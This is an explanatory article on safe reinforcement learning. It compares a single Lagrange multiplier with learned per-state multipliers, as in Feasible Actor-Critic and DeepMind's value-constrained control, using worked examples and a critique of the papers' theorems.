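# Feasible actor-critic and other actor-critic methods that learn a safety multiplier for each state

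## Why can a policy meet its safety limit on average and still be unsafe in particular states?

In safe reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. A delivery robot, for instance, might earn reward for each parcel and incur harm for each collision. Researchers usually apply the limit to the harm expected over a whole run, averaged over all the situations in which a run may start. This average can meet the limit even when the expected harm from some starting situations is well above it. Training then enforces the limit through one adjustable number, a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily harm counts against reward. To address this, *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) replaced that number with a neural network that returns a separate weight for each situation.

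### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The learner, or agent, acts in an environment one time step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state, represented by a list of numbers such as a robot's joint angles, or a car's speed and its distance from the obstacle ahead. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks the action given the state. It may choose one action outright or assign probabilities to the possible actions, and in current practice it is a neural network whose weights are adjusted during training. An episode is one run, and its first state is drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The initial states are those in which an episode can begin, and the visited states are all those the agent encounters along the way.

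The agent tries to maximize its expected discounted return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first part of a tutorial, gives two reasons for discounting: cash now is better than cash later, and an infinite sum of undiscounted rewards may not have a finite value. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The value of a state, v(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following the policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards.

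Safety is represented by a second signal alongside reward, called the cost, which is often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Everything defined for reward has a counterpart for cost. For example, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines cost value functions by replacing reward with cost in the usual definitions. The cost value v_C(s) is the expected discounted sum of future cost from state s under the current policy. With 0-or-1 costs and a discount factor γ = 0.99, it ranges from 0 (never unsafe) to 100 (unsafe at every step).

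The agent has to estimate these values. In an actor-critic method, one network, the actor, is the policy, and another, the critic, estimates Q. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop for a simulated running robot. The agent acts and stores each transition (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer, which in their setup keeps the latest 100,000. At every step, the algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer, typically 256 transitions. It moves the critic's estimate for each sampled state and action towards the reward that followed plus γ times the critic's estimate at the next state. It then moves the actor towards actions with higher critic estimates. A safe version of the method also stores the cost of each step and trains a second critic on it, the cost critic Q_C(s,a).

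On-policy algorithms such as TRPO and PPO learn only from data collected by the current policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that their buffer is cleared after every policy update. Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 and SAC keep the replay buffer and reuse it. According to OpenAI's *Algorithms* tutorial, on-policy methods are more stable because they directly optimise the policy's performance, but they need more experience. It describes off-policy methods as needing less data but sometimes brittle, because a critic that fits its equations well does not guarantee a good policy.

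The states in the replay buffer came from older policies, so their mix differs from the mix the current policy would visit. This mismatch matters a good deal once each state has its own weight on cost. Vernade and colleagues warn that it can lead to suboptimal solutions, but they also cite theory and experiments in which large enough networks avoid this problem.

The plain objective contains only reward, so none of this machinery keeps the agent out of harm. Vernade and colleagues note that any safety property has to go into the reward signal, and that the agent may still violate it during learning. A designer could subtract a fixed penalty for each unsafe step, but the right size is hard to choose. If the penalty is too small, the agent accepts the harm in exchange for reward, and if it is too large, the agent may learn never to move. It is easier to state how much harm is acceptable and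 let training find the penalty.

### One limit and one multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process makes that statement precise. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Eitan Altman treated the theory at book length in 1999, and the problem has this form:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]  subject to  C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected discounted return, C(π) is the expected discounted sum of cost, and d is the cost limit. Both expectations average over the initial states and any later randomness. New work, including *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026), still starts from this formula.

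Safety rules are not naturally stated as discounted sums, so they have to be converted. Ma and colleagues convert the rule that at most 10% of steps may be unsafe into a limit d on the discounted sum. If unsafe steps are spread evenly over a long episode, d ≈ 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.99.

The average constraint limits only C(π), the mean of v_C(s) over the initial states. Suppose the limit is 10 and there are ten equally likely starting states. One leads to an episode in which every step is unsafe, and the other nine lead to episodes with no unsafe steps. The cost values are 100 and 0, their mean is 10, and the policy meets the limit. In general, if a fraction p of episodes begin in a state, its cost value can be as high as d/p without breaking the average constraint, provided the other states have low enough cost values, so the constraint protects rarer starting states less.

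To solve the constrained problem, most algorithms fold the constraint into the objective. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d),  λ ≥ 0

and the scalar multiplier λ is the weight on cost. (Many papers flip the sign and minimise; the content is the same.) Fix λ, and the term λd no longer affects the choice of policy. What remains is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc in place of r, which is the policy step in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026). That explains much of the method's popularity: any base algorithm, on-policy or off-policy, will serve.

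The multiplier has its own update, dual ascent:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

with a small step size η. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) has it in this form, with C(π) measured on previous episodes. If the policy is over the limit, λ rises and the next policy pays more for cost. If there is room to spare, λ falls, and the floor at zero stops it from ever turning cost into a reward. Training alternates the two updates.

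Slater's condition is the standard condition under which the Lagrangian method finds the answer to the original constrained problem. It requires at least one policy to keep its cost strictly below the limit. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this condition to get strong duality, which means that the Lagrangian and constrained problems have the same optimal value. This result is about exact optima, and it does not guarantee that two neural networks and a multiplier will converge to an optimum when trained simultaneously.

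At the optimum, the multiplier λ, the cost C(π) and the limit d satisfy complementary slackness, λ × (C(π) − d) = 0, so at least one factor is zero. If the cost is strictly below the limit, the limit is not restricting the policy and the multiplier is zero. If the multiplier is positive, the cost equals the limit, because dual ascent can stop changing a positive λ only where C(π) = d. Ma and colleagues assume strong duality and give the same relation for each state, in a problem with one constraint and one multiplier per state. They list two cases, a zero multiplier with the cost value below the limit and a positive multiplier with the cost value at the limit. The multiplier can also be zero when the cost value is at the limit, if the unconstrained optimum happens to fall exactly there.

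According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a high multiplier at the optimum also means the agent gives up a lot of reward to bring the corresponding cost down.

### Two starting states, worked through

Suppose an episode begins in state A or state B with equal probability. The policy picks one speed, x, in each state, and the two speeds may differ. The reward value is 8x − x² in both states, so it rises with speed up to x = 4 and falls after that. The cost value is x in A and 3x in B. A could be an open road and B a narrow one, where each unit of speed brings three times the risk. The cost limit is 6.

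Without a constraint, the policy would choose speed 4 everywhere. The cost values would then be 4 and 12, and their mean of 8 would exceed the safety limit.

Now impose the average constraint. Since each state has probability ½, the Lagrangian is

½(8x_A − x_A²) + ½(8x_B − x_B²) − λ(½x_A + ½·3x_B − 6)

For a given λ, the best speeds are those at which the slope in each variable is zero:

- in A, 8 − 2x_A − λ = 0, so x_A = 4 − λ/2;
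- in B, 8 − 2x_B − 3λ = 0, so x_B = 4 − 3λ/2.

The mean cost value is then ½(4 − λ/2) + ½(12 − 9λ/2) = 8 − 2.5λ. At λ = 0 this is 8, which exceeds the limit of 6, so the constraint must bind. Setting 8 − 2.5λ = 6 gives λ = 0.8. The speeds are 3.6 in A and 2.8 in B, and the cost values are 3.6 and 3 × 2.8 = 8.4. Their mean is exactly 6, and every condition of the constrained problem holds, but an agent that starts in B has an expected cost 40% above the limit. The reward values are 15.84 and 14.56, with a mean of 15.2.

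Dual ascent also reaches λ = 0.8 when the step size η is 0.2, supposing that the policy finds its best speeds after each change in λ. At λ = 0, the mean cost value is 8, which is 2 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.2 × 2 to 0.4. The mean cost value then falls to 7 and λ rises to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.75, halving its distance from 0.8 each time. With η = 0.8, λ jumps from 0 to 1.6, the mean cost value drops to 4, and the next step returns λ to 0, so the cycle repeats forever. In real training, the policy also lags behind the latest multiplier.

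If each state has its own limit of 6 and its own multiplier, the Lagrangian becomes the mean over the two states of v(s) − λ(s)(v_C(s) − 6). Each state's speed and multiplier appear only in that state's term, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each state.

In state A, the unconstrained speed of 4 has a cost value of 4, which is under the limit of 6. The constraint does not bind, so λ(A) = 0 and the speed stays at 4. Dual ascent would make λ(A) negative, but the multiplier is not allowed to go below zero.

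In B, speed 4 has a cost value of 12, so the policy has to slow to x = 2, where the cost value 3x equals the limit of 6. For that speed to be the best choice, the slope 8 − 2x − 3λ(B) must be zero at x = 2, which gives λ(B) = 4/3. (If the penalty is not weighted by the probability ½, the multiplier is 2/3 and the speeds are the same.) The cost values are then 4 and 6, the reward values are 16 and 12, and the mean reward is 14.

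| | No constraint | Average constraint | One constraint per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on cost in A / B | 0 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0 / 4/3 |
| Speed in A / B | 4 / 4 | 3.6 / 2.8 | 4 / 2 |
| Cost value in A / B | 4 / 12 | 3.6 / 8.4 | 4 / 6 |
| Mean cost value | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean reward value | 16 | 15.2 | 14 |

The single multiplier slows the agent in A, where full speed was within the limit, and does not slow it enough in B. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the usual result of a uniform penalty in practice, with the policy overly conservative in safe regions and still unsafe in hazardous ones. Raising the multiplier to λ = 4/3 for both states brings B down to its limit, but it also slows A to 3.33 unnecessarily, and the mean reward is 13.78, compared with 14 for separate multipliers.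 The gap is small here because A is barely affected. It would widen if most starting states were like A and a few were far more dangerous than B.

The average constraint is suitable when only the total cost matters. At the optimum, the reward lost per unit of cost removed is the same in both states, so the constraint cuts total cost with the least loss of reward. At a mean cost value of 5, the same as in the last column of the table, it gives a mean reward of 14.2, compared with 14 under separate limits. If the cost is fuel or wear on a fleet, for example, 8.4 in one state and 3.6 in the other is a sensible allocation. But if the limit is meant to protect whoever is in state B, a cost below the limit in state A does not protect them. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) names autonomous driving and robot manipulation as tasks that need constraints on every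 state. The choice between the two constraints therefore depends on what the cost represents, which cannot be determined from the Lagrangian.

The separate limits worked in the example partly because the policy could set its speed in B without changing its speed in A. A neural network shares its weights between all states, so correcting its behavior in one state can change its behavior in others, and the division into two problems holds only approximately.

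Ma and colleagues found the same failure in a braking task. A car approaches a fixed obstacle and can brake at no more than 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 40 metres from 20 m/s. They trained a policy with a scalar multiplier, using only starting points from which the car could stop in time, and then tested it from about 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. The starting points from which it avoided a collision matched poorly with those from which physics predicts it could. They compared the two regions as maps, without counting errors, and used a basic policy gradient method, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

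### Which averages remain

Giving every state its own limit removes the average over starting states, but the cost value v_C(s) is still an expectation over chance events after the start. A cost value of 6 in B can come from many harmless episodes and a few very harmful ones. For this reason, some methods put the limit on a percentile of the cost instead. These methods account for bad luck across episodes, but Ma and colleagues point out that they still pool episodes from all starting states, so an individual state can remain unsafe.

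The cost value is also a sum over time, so an agent can do something unsafe at one step and stay under the limit by behaving well at the rest. Zhang and colleagues object to this too, and define safety more strictly, as a condition that must hold at every time step. A cost value can express this condition if the cost is 1 at each violation and 0 otherwise, and the limit is zero, because the sum is then zero only if there are no violations. "Statewise" can mean either this strict condition or, as in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, a positive limit on the cost value of each state. Neither can hold in every state, since a car moving too fast to stop or turn before it reaches a wall will hit it whatever the policy does.

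A table can hold the multipliers for two starting states, but a robot's state is a vector of real numbers, so there are infinitely many states, and a constraint on each requires infinitely many multipliers. Adding up the violations over all states and penalising the total with a single number avoids this, but, as Zhang and colleagues observe, it again applies the same penalty across the whole state space.

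## How did earlier work give each state its own multiplier?

A network can return a multiplier for each of infinitely many states, just as a critic network returns a value for each. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind trained such a network in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), two years before *Feasible Actor-Critic*.

Reinforcement learning on robots often produces jittery policies that switch the motors between extreme settings many times a second, which engineers call bang-bang control. Such a policy can earn full reward in simulation, but it wastes energy and wears out a real machine. To avoid this, Bohez and colleagues set a required level of task performance and trained the policy to minimise effort while meeting it, instead of tuning a fixed penalty for effort.

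### A floor under the reward

This reverses the roles that reward and cost had in the previous section. The reward r measures success at the task, and the cost c measures something to keep low, such as motor force or electrical power. The designer sets a minimum reward per step, r_min. Earned at every step, it adds up to v_min = r_min/(1 − γ), so a minimum speed of 0.5 m/s becomes a floor of 50 when γ = 0.99. The problem is

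minimise E[Q_C(s,a)]  subject to  v(s) ≥ v_min for every state s that the policy visits

A floor on the average alone would let a walking robot alternate between too fast and too slow, which is why they wanted one for each state. The Lagrangian is

max_π E_s[ min_{λ(s) ≥ 0} E_a[ λ(s)(Q(s,a) − v_min) − Q_C(s,a) ] ]

Here λ(s) multiplies the reward term, so the weight on cost relative to reward is 1/λ(s). A large multiplier pushes the policy to complete the task, and a small one lets it save effort.

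Bohez and colleagues assumed that nearby states have similar multipliers, just as critics assume that nearby states have similar values. They therefore made λ(s) an extra output of the critic. One network has shared layers and separate outputs for Q, Q_C and λ, and each training step updates all three together on a batch from the replay buffer. The loss for the multiplier is

L_λ = E_batch[ max(0, λ(s)) (Q(s,a) − v_min) ]

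and, where λ(s) is positive, gradient descent changes the network weights w by

w ← w − η E_batch[ (Q(s,a) − v_min) ∇λ(s) ]

When the estimated value of a state is below the floor, the bracket is negative and the step raises λ for that state; when the value is above the floor, the step lowers λ. This is dual ascent with the sign reversed, because the violation is now a value that is too low. The gradient of this loss does not pass through Q, since training could then reduce the loss by changing the critic's estimate of the reward.

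The critic's total loss is the sum of the two value losses and β L_λ, where β sets the weight of L_λ. β had to be tuned, and ranged from 1 on the benchmark tasks to 0.0001 on a real robot arm. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, by contrast, the multiplier has its own network and learning rate. An algorithm called MPO then improves the policy against the combined value. For each sampled state, MPO draws a set of actions, gives more weight to those with higher estimated value, and fits the new policy to the weighted set. Any other method that learns from a value estimate would also work.

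The constraint covers the states that the current policy visits, but the loss averages over the replay buffer, which includes states visited by earlier policies. The choice of actions is also a little ambiguous, because the equation averages over actions the current policy would take, while the pseudocode uses the stored state-action pairs.

There are two devices for keeping the multiplier non-negative. For a single multiplier, the derivation learns λ′ = log λ, so that λ = exp(λ′) is always positive. It also divides the objective by 1 + λ:

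[λ(Q(s,a) − v_min) − Q_C(s,a)] / (1 + λ)

The weights on reward and cost are then λ/(1 + λ) and 1/(1 + λ), which sum to 1. Without this normalisation, λ can grow very large early in training, when the robot cannot yet do the task, and large swings in the objective destabilise the policy. λ′ is also capped and starts at the cap, so training begins almost entirely on the task. The pseudocode for the version with one multiplier per state uses max(0, λ(s)) instead. With this formula, if the network's raw output for a state drops below zero, the loss there is flat, so a later violation in that state cannot raise the multiplier directly. The multiplier can then recover only if training on other states changes the shared weights.

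The floor can also depend on a goal variable z, which the policy, the critic and the multiplier all receive as input. The floor becomes v_min(z) and the multiplier becomes λ(s,z). Because z is sampled at random during training, a single agent learns to walk at a range of speeds and can change speed on request.

### What the experiments measured

Bohez and colleagues first tested their method on three simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart, make a humanoid stand, or make a humanoid walk. The standard reward lies between 0 and 1 and includes a bonus for gentle control. They trained one agent on that reward, one on the reward without the bonus, and one to minimise the size of the control signal, subject to a floor of 0.9 per step on the reward without the bonus. The table gives average reward and control penalty over whole episodes.

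| Task | Floor of 0.9 | No control term | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.891 / 0.302 | 0.885 / 1.918 | 0.895 / 0.733 |
| Humanoid stand | 0.961 / 5.608 | 0.964 / 37.19 | 0.952 / 27.52 |
| Humanoid walk | 0.869 / 21.60 | 0.953 / 26.84 | 0.957 / 29.57 |

On the standing task, the penalty fell by 80% compared with the standard reward, with no loss of reward. Walking involved a trade-off, since a humanoid can save effort by slowing down. The walking average of 0.869 is below the floor because each episode includes the time it takes to get going; over the second half, the average was 0.903. These tests compare a learned multiplier with a fixed bonus or no bonus, so they don't show the effect of varying the multiplier by state.

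The main experiment compares a single multiplier with one for each state. It used a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, on rough ground that changed with every episode. The robot could not see the terrain, its sensors were noisy, and its commands took effect 20 milliseconds late, as on the real hardware. Reward was forward speed, and cost was the electrical power of the motors plus a penalty when the legs hit the body. With a minimum speed of 0.5 m/s, the agent with a single multiplier alternated between walking too slowly, using little power, and too fast, using a lot, before it eventually settled. The agent with a multiplier for each state stayed closer to the target speed, used slightly less power, and had lower multipliers on average. This is early evidence that statewise multipliers work better than a scalar one on the same base algorithm, but it consists of training curves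 at one target speed, on one robot.

In their comparison with a fixed penalty coefficient, Bohez and colleagues capped the baseline's reward at the target speed, to remove the incentive to go faster, and tried four coefficients. With a coefficient of 0.003 the robot stood still, and with 0.0001 it went well over the target speed. The best of the four was 0.001. Each entry below is the average speed error in m/s and the power penalty in watts, over four training runs with 100 test episodes each.

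| Target speed (m/s) | Fixed coefficient, 0.001 | Learned multiplier, one agent per speed | Learned multiplier, one agent for all speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 / 104 | +0.01 / 127 | 0.00 / 142 |
| 0.2 | −0.01 / 210 | +0.03 / 107 | +0.04 / 175 |
| 0.3 | +0.06 / 155 | +0.04 / 90 | +0.02 / 188 |
| 0.4 | +0.06 / 196 | +0.05 / 133 | +0.05 / 253 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 / 251 | +0.05 / 143 | +0.05 / 361 |

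At 0.2 m/s and above, the learned multiplier cut the penalty by 32% to 49%. At 0.1 m/s, the fixed coefficient used less power but fell just short of the target. The learned agents also used more power at 0.1 m/s than at 0.3 m/s, which may be noise, since there were only four runs.

At 0.5 m/s, the agent trained for every speed used two and a half times the power of the agent trained for that speed alone. Bohez and colleagues attributed this to its gait, because it changed speed by changing its stride length and long strides made its legs collide. At a target of 0.6 m/s, outside its training range, it fell 0.04 m/s short and used 774 watts. Agents with fixed coefficients did no better as a group when they had to cover every speed, because the best coefficient changed with the target speed.

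The last experiment used a real Sawyer robot arm, which had to move a small cube to a target while keeping it visible to a camera despite obstacles. The reward was visibility, required at least 95% of the time, and the negative cost was closeness to the target. The policy met the visibility requirement after about 200 training steps, and its reaching then improved before levelling off after about 2,500. By the end, the objective put about 80% of its weight on reaching and 20% on visibility, which corresponds to an average λ of about 0.25. The experiment included no competing method and only one arrangement of obstacles.

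### From saving effort to preventing harm

Keeping a cube in view is already close to a safety rule, and a change of variables turns the method into one for safety. Take the signal 1 − c, which is 1 on each safe step, as the quantity with a floor, and take the task reward with its sign flipped as the quantity to minimise. The value of the safety signal is 1/(1 − γ) − v_C(s), so the limit v_C(s) ≤ d becomes a floor of 1/(1 − γ) − d. With γ = 0.99 and d = 10 the floor is 90. The expression that the policy maximises is now

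Q(s,a) − λ(s)(Q_C(s,a) − d)

which is the statewise Lagrangian for a cost limit, and λ(s) is again a weight on cost. Bohez and colleagues themselves noted that their derivation applies equally to constraints on cost.

The aims still differ. A floor on value allows a robot to walk a little too slowly for a moment, which does no damage. Standing still for one step lowers a value of 50 by 0.5, and the robot can make that up by walking slightly faster later. Bohez and colleagues bounded a discounted sum over the future at each state, although they described their constraints as acting on instantaneous values. For a limit on collisions, such a bound has the weakness of cost values described in the previous section.

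They also paid little attention to states where no policy can satisfy the constraint. They observed that no policy can meet a minimum reward while a pendulum is still swinging up, and suggested a minimum that varies with the state, but they kept it fixed in their experiments. This omission is a minor problem when the goal is to reduce wasted effort, but it is central to safety, because an agent needs to know which situations it cannot get out of.

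### Was feasible actor-critic the first?

Ma and colleagues introduced feasible actor-critic as "the first model-free constrained RL method that considers statewise safety", meaning safety for each initial state. A model-free method learns from experience without a model of how the environment responds. They attributed the gap in earlier work to the difficulty of summing a constraint over infinitely many states. Bohez and colleagues had already avoided that difficulty by averaging over sampled states, but *Feasible Actor-Critic* does not cite their paper.

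Even earlier, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) limited the risk of individual states in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They marked some states as errors, such as a tank level outside its permitted range, and defined a state's risk as the probability of ending in an error state from it. This risk is a cost value, with a cost of 1 for reaching an error state and no discounting. Their agent had to maximise reward while keeping the risk of every state in a chosen set below a threshold, and it learned from experience, without a model.

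It did so with one weight for all states. The weight on reward started at zero and rose until the risk in some state in the set exceeded the threshold. On a six-by-six grid, where 21% of moves went astray and the threshold was 0.13, the policy that ignored risk exceeded the threshold in two of the 25 non-error states, while the algorithm's policy exceeded it in none. With a single weight, the most dangerous state determines how cautious the agent is everywhere, as with the uniform multiplier of 4/3 in the earlier example with two speeds. The larger application, the control of a feed tank, limited the risk of only one starting state.

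*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) gives each state its own limit without a multiplier. The policy takes a cost budget as an input, chooses the mixture of actions with the most reward whose expected future cost fits the budget, and sets the budget for the next step. The method doesn't need known dynamics, but it requires a finite set of actions.

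Other model-free work had considered safety state by state but ignored the reward. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), co-written by the first author of *Feasible Actor-Critic*, cites methods from 2019 and 2021 that learn the worst future violation from each state and then follow the safest policy. It also cites "preliminary" studies from the same years that constrain how densely the agent visits each state. It credits Ma and colleagues with a more general Lagrangian treatment that uses approximated multipliers.

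Later authors have mostly repeated the claim in some form. Zhang and colleagues give feasible actor-critic as their example of a multiplier network and cite it for the idea. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for safe driving research, credits feasible actor-critic with introducing "state-wise constraints for cumulative cost-return", though Geibel and Wysotzki already had essentially the same kind of constraint.

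The 2021 claim is too broad if read literally, but feasible actor-critic is the first of these methods to maximise reward under a safety limit on the cost value of each feasible initial state while using a learned network to supply the multipliers. The restriction to feasible states has the least precedent in the work of Bohez and colleagues. Ma and colleagues went on to use the size of the multiplier as a sign of which states are infeasible.

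## What does feasible actor-critic set out to solve, and what is proved about it?

Some states are unsafe under every policy, so Ma and colleagues require safety only where it is possible. A state is feasible if at least one policy keeps its cost value v_C(s) at or below the limit d. These states form the feasible region, and all others form the infeasible region, where v_C(s) > d under every policy.

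Every policy also has its own feasible region, the set of states that it keeps within the limit. This region always lies inside the full region. Better training can enlarge it, but the full region depends only on the environment and the limit.

In the braking task, the car can decelerate at up to 5 m/s², so at speed v it needs at least v²/10 metres to stop, and a starting point is feasible when v² ≤ 10 × distance to the obstacle. Starting at 10 m/s, 8 metres from the obstacle, is infeasible because even full braking only slows the car to about 4.5 m/s before it hits. The choice of policy still matters there, because a car that never brakes hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. Ma and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round in the caption of the figure that maps the feasible region, which would make a car feasible only when it is too close to stop. Their appendix has the correct form.

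A positive cost limit can make a state count as feasible even when a crash is unavoidable. Suppose that an agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step after a crash, with γ = 0.99, so a crash now has a cost value of 100. If a crash 230 steps ahead is unavoidable, the cost value is 0.99²³⁰ × 100 ≈ 9.9, which is within a limit of 10. Yu and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a state is feasible only if some policy avoids every violation from then on. A car moving too fast to avoid a nearby obstacle has not yet violated a constraint, but its state is infeasible under this definition.

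Let p(s) be the probability that an episode begins in state s. The initial states are those with p(s) > 0, and the feasible initial states are those that also lie in the feasible region. The statewise problem is then

maximise E[v(s)], with s drawn from p,  subject to v_C(s) ≤ d for every feasible initial state s

and a policy that meets all these constraints is a feasible policy. Infeasible starts have no constraint here, so the problem as written asks only for reward from them. Ma and colleagues want the safest possible behaviour in those states, and they rely on the multiplier to produce it. Yu and colleagues later put this aim into the objective itself, which rewards the policy for return from feasible starts and for the smallest possible violation from infeasible ones.

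The constraints apply only where an episode begins, and meeting them there does not guarantee meeting them at later states. The cost value satisfies v_C(s) = c + γE[v_C(s′)], where c is the cost of the current step and s′ is the next state. Suppose the limit is 10 and γ = 0.99. If an episode starts with a cost value of 10 and the first step is harmless (c = 0), the expected cost value at the next state is 10/0.99 ≈ 10.1, which is over the limit because the same future harm is one step nearer and so is discounted less.

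### From a sum over states to an average

With one multiplier μ(s) for each constraint, the Lagrangian is

E[v(s)] − Σ μ(s)(v_C(s) − d)

where the sum runs over the feasible initial states. Training cannot use this form directly. The sum has infinitely many terms when states are continuous, and nobody knows in advance which states are feasible. Ma and colleagues replace it with the statewise Lagrangian

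E[ v(s) − λ(s)(v_C(s) − d) ], with s drawn from p

which a program can estimate by averaging over sampled states. (In practice they draw the samples from the replay buffer, which has a different mix of states.)

Theorem 7 in their paper justifies the replacement. The average penalty is a sum over states in which each term carries the factor p(s), and this factor can go with the constraint instead of the multiplier:

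Σ p(s) λ(s)(v_C(s) − d) = Σ λ(s) [p(s)(v_C(s) − d)]

The right-hand side is the penalty for a problem with the constraints p(s)(v_C(s) − d) ≤ 0. In any state where an episode can begin, p(s) is positive, so dividing by it gives v_C(s) ≤ d. The two problems therefore allow the same policies and have the same optimum. Only the multipliers differ, with μ(s) = p(s)λ(s), which is why the multiplier for state B in the earlier example is 4/3 in one form and 2/3 in the other.

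The average form also protects rare starting states. The reward and the penalty for a state are both multiplied by p(s), so the balance between them does not depend on how often episodes begin there. If B were the start of one episode in a thousand, λ(B) would still be 4/3 and the speed in B would still be 2. The average constraint, by contrast, allows a rarer state to have a higher cost value.

Theorem 7 assumes that an optimal multiplier exists, which fails whenever infeasible initial states have positive probability. Suppose 1% of episodes begin 8 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s. The excess v_C(s) − d is then positive under every policy, so the penalty 0.01 × λ(s) × (v_C(s) − d) grows without bound as λ(s) rises, and no value of λ(s) is optimal. The proof does not cover this case because it keeps only the feasible states when it turns the average into a sum. That step is correct if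 episodes never begin in infeasible states. Ma and colleagues could arrange this in the braking task because they knew the formula for the feasible region, but they accept that some infeasible states are inevitable in their other experiments.

Yu and colleagues deal with this by capping the multiplier at a large value, λ_max. They prove that as the cap grows, the policy that solves the averaged Lagrangian approaches the desired policy, which is safe from feasible starts and as safe as possible from infeasible ones. For any fixed cap the match is only approximate. With a cap of 1 in the two-state example, the agent in B would drive at 2.5 and have a cost value of 7.5, although B is feasible. The cap has to exceed the largest multiplier required for any feasible state, which the designer does not know beforehand.

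An optimal multiplier can also fail to exist when every start is feasible, if the policy cannot treat each state separately. Suppose that the starting state s lies anywhere between 1 and 3, the cost value is s × x, the limit is 6, and the policy must use one speed x for all starts. The limit binds only at s = 3, where it caps x at 2. By complementary slackness, λ(s) must be zero at every other start. But an average over a continuous range of starts gives no weight to a single point, so no finite λ(3) can keep x from exceeding 2. A multiplier network can only approximate the solution with a tall, narrow peak near s = 3. This example is extreme, but a policy network shares its weights between states, so a milder version of the problem is likely in practice.

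### Reading feasibility from the multiplier

Ma and colleagues use the trained multiplier network to identify which states are feasible. By complementary slackness, they place a state with a zero multiplier inside the feasible region, and a state with a positive, finite multiplier on its boundary. In an infeasible state, v_C(s) − d stays positive under every policy, so dual ascent raises the multiplier without bound. Since a network trained for a finite time never outputs infinity, they treat any multiplier above a heuristic cut-off as infinite. At the optimum, the reward gradient balances the cost gradient times the multiplier, so they set the cut-off to the ratio of the average sizes of these two gradients, which was 2 in their safe-exploration tasks.

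In the middle case, the multiplier shows less than this reading suggests. State B has a multiplier of 4/3 because pursuing reward raises the agent's cost value to the limit. An agent that stood still there would have a cost value of zero, so B is far from infeasible. A positive multiplier means that a state is on the boundary of the current policy's feasible region, which can be far from the boundary of the full feasible region.

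A related weakness is that the cut-off can label feasible states infeasible. For a feasible state at its limit, the multiplier equals the ratio of the reward gradient to the cost gradient. The cut-off is an average ratio, so it is a typical finite multiplier, and many feasible states may have multipliers above it. In the two-state example at the statewise optimum, the reward slopes are 0 in A and 4 in B, and the cost slopes are 1 and 3. Both pairs average 2, so the cut-off is 2/2 = 1. The multiplier in B is 4/3, so the rule wrongly labels B infeasible. Ma and colleagues describe the rule as the simplest choice and leave a better one to future work.

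Feasible Actor-Critic proves that the multiplier λ diverges in an infeasible state, but it can also diverge in a feasible one. Take a single state with reward value 8x − x², cost value x² and a limit of zero. The state is feasible because x = 0 meets the limit. For a given λ, the best x is 4/(1 + λ), which is positive however large λ becomes, so dual ascent never stops raising λ. This happens because no policy can get strictly below a limit of zero, which breaks Slater's condition. Setting the limit to zero to forbid all violations carries this risk.

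A multiplier may also keep rising because a safe action exists but the policy has not yet found it, or because the cost critic's estimate is too high. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a multiplier network that learns more slowly than the policy captures the overall trend of feasibility. If some policy during training made a state feasible, the multiplier should reflect it. This helps when the policy found a safe action and then lost it, but not when no policy in the training run ever found one.

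### Safety in every starting state implies safety on average

Theorem 8 compares the statewise constraint with the average constraint, on the condition that all initial states are feasible. A feasible policy then has v_C(s) ≤ d at every start, so

C(π) = Σ p(s) v_C(s) ≤ Σ p(s) d = d

because the probabilities sum to 1. Any policy that is safe from every start therefore meets the average constraint too. The reverse is false, as the cost value of 8.4 in state B showed.

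The condition on initial states is necessary. If some initial states are infeasible, a policy can satisfy every constraint in the statewise problem and still exceed the average limit, because the excess cost from the infeasible states can be greater than the amount by which the others stay under the limit.

### The claim about reward

Ma and colleagues also claim, in Theorem 9, that the best statewise-safe policy earns at least as much expected reward as the best policy under the average constraint. Their abstract presents this as a guarantee that feasible actor-critic outperforms earlier methods in "both constraint satisfaction and reward optimization". The theorem assumes that the reward value is concave and the cost value convex in the state and the policy together, that the policy can represent any function, and that Slater's condition holds in each state.

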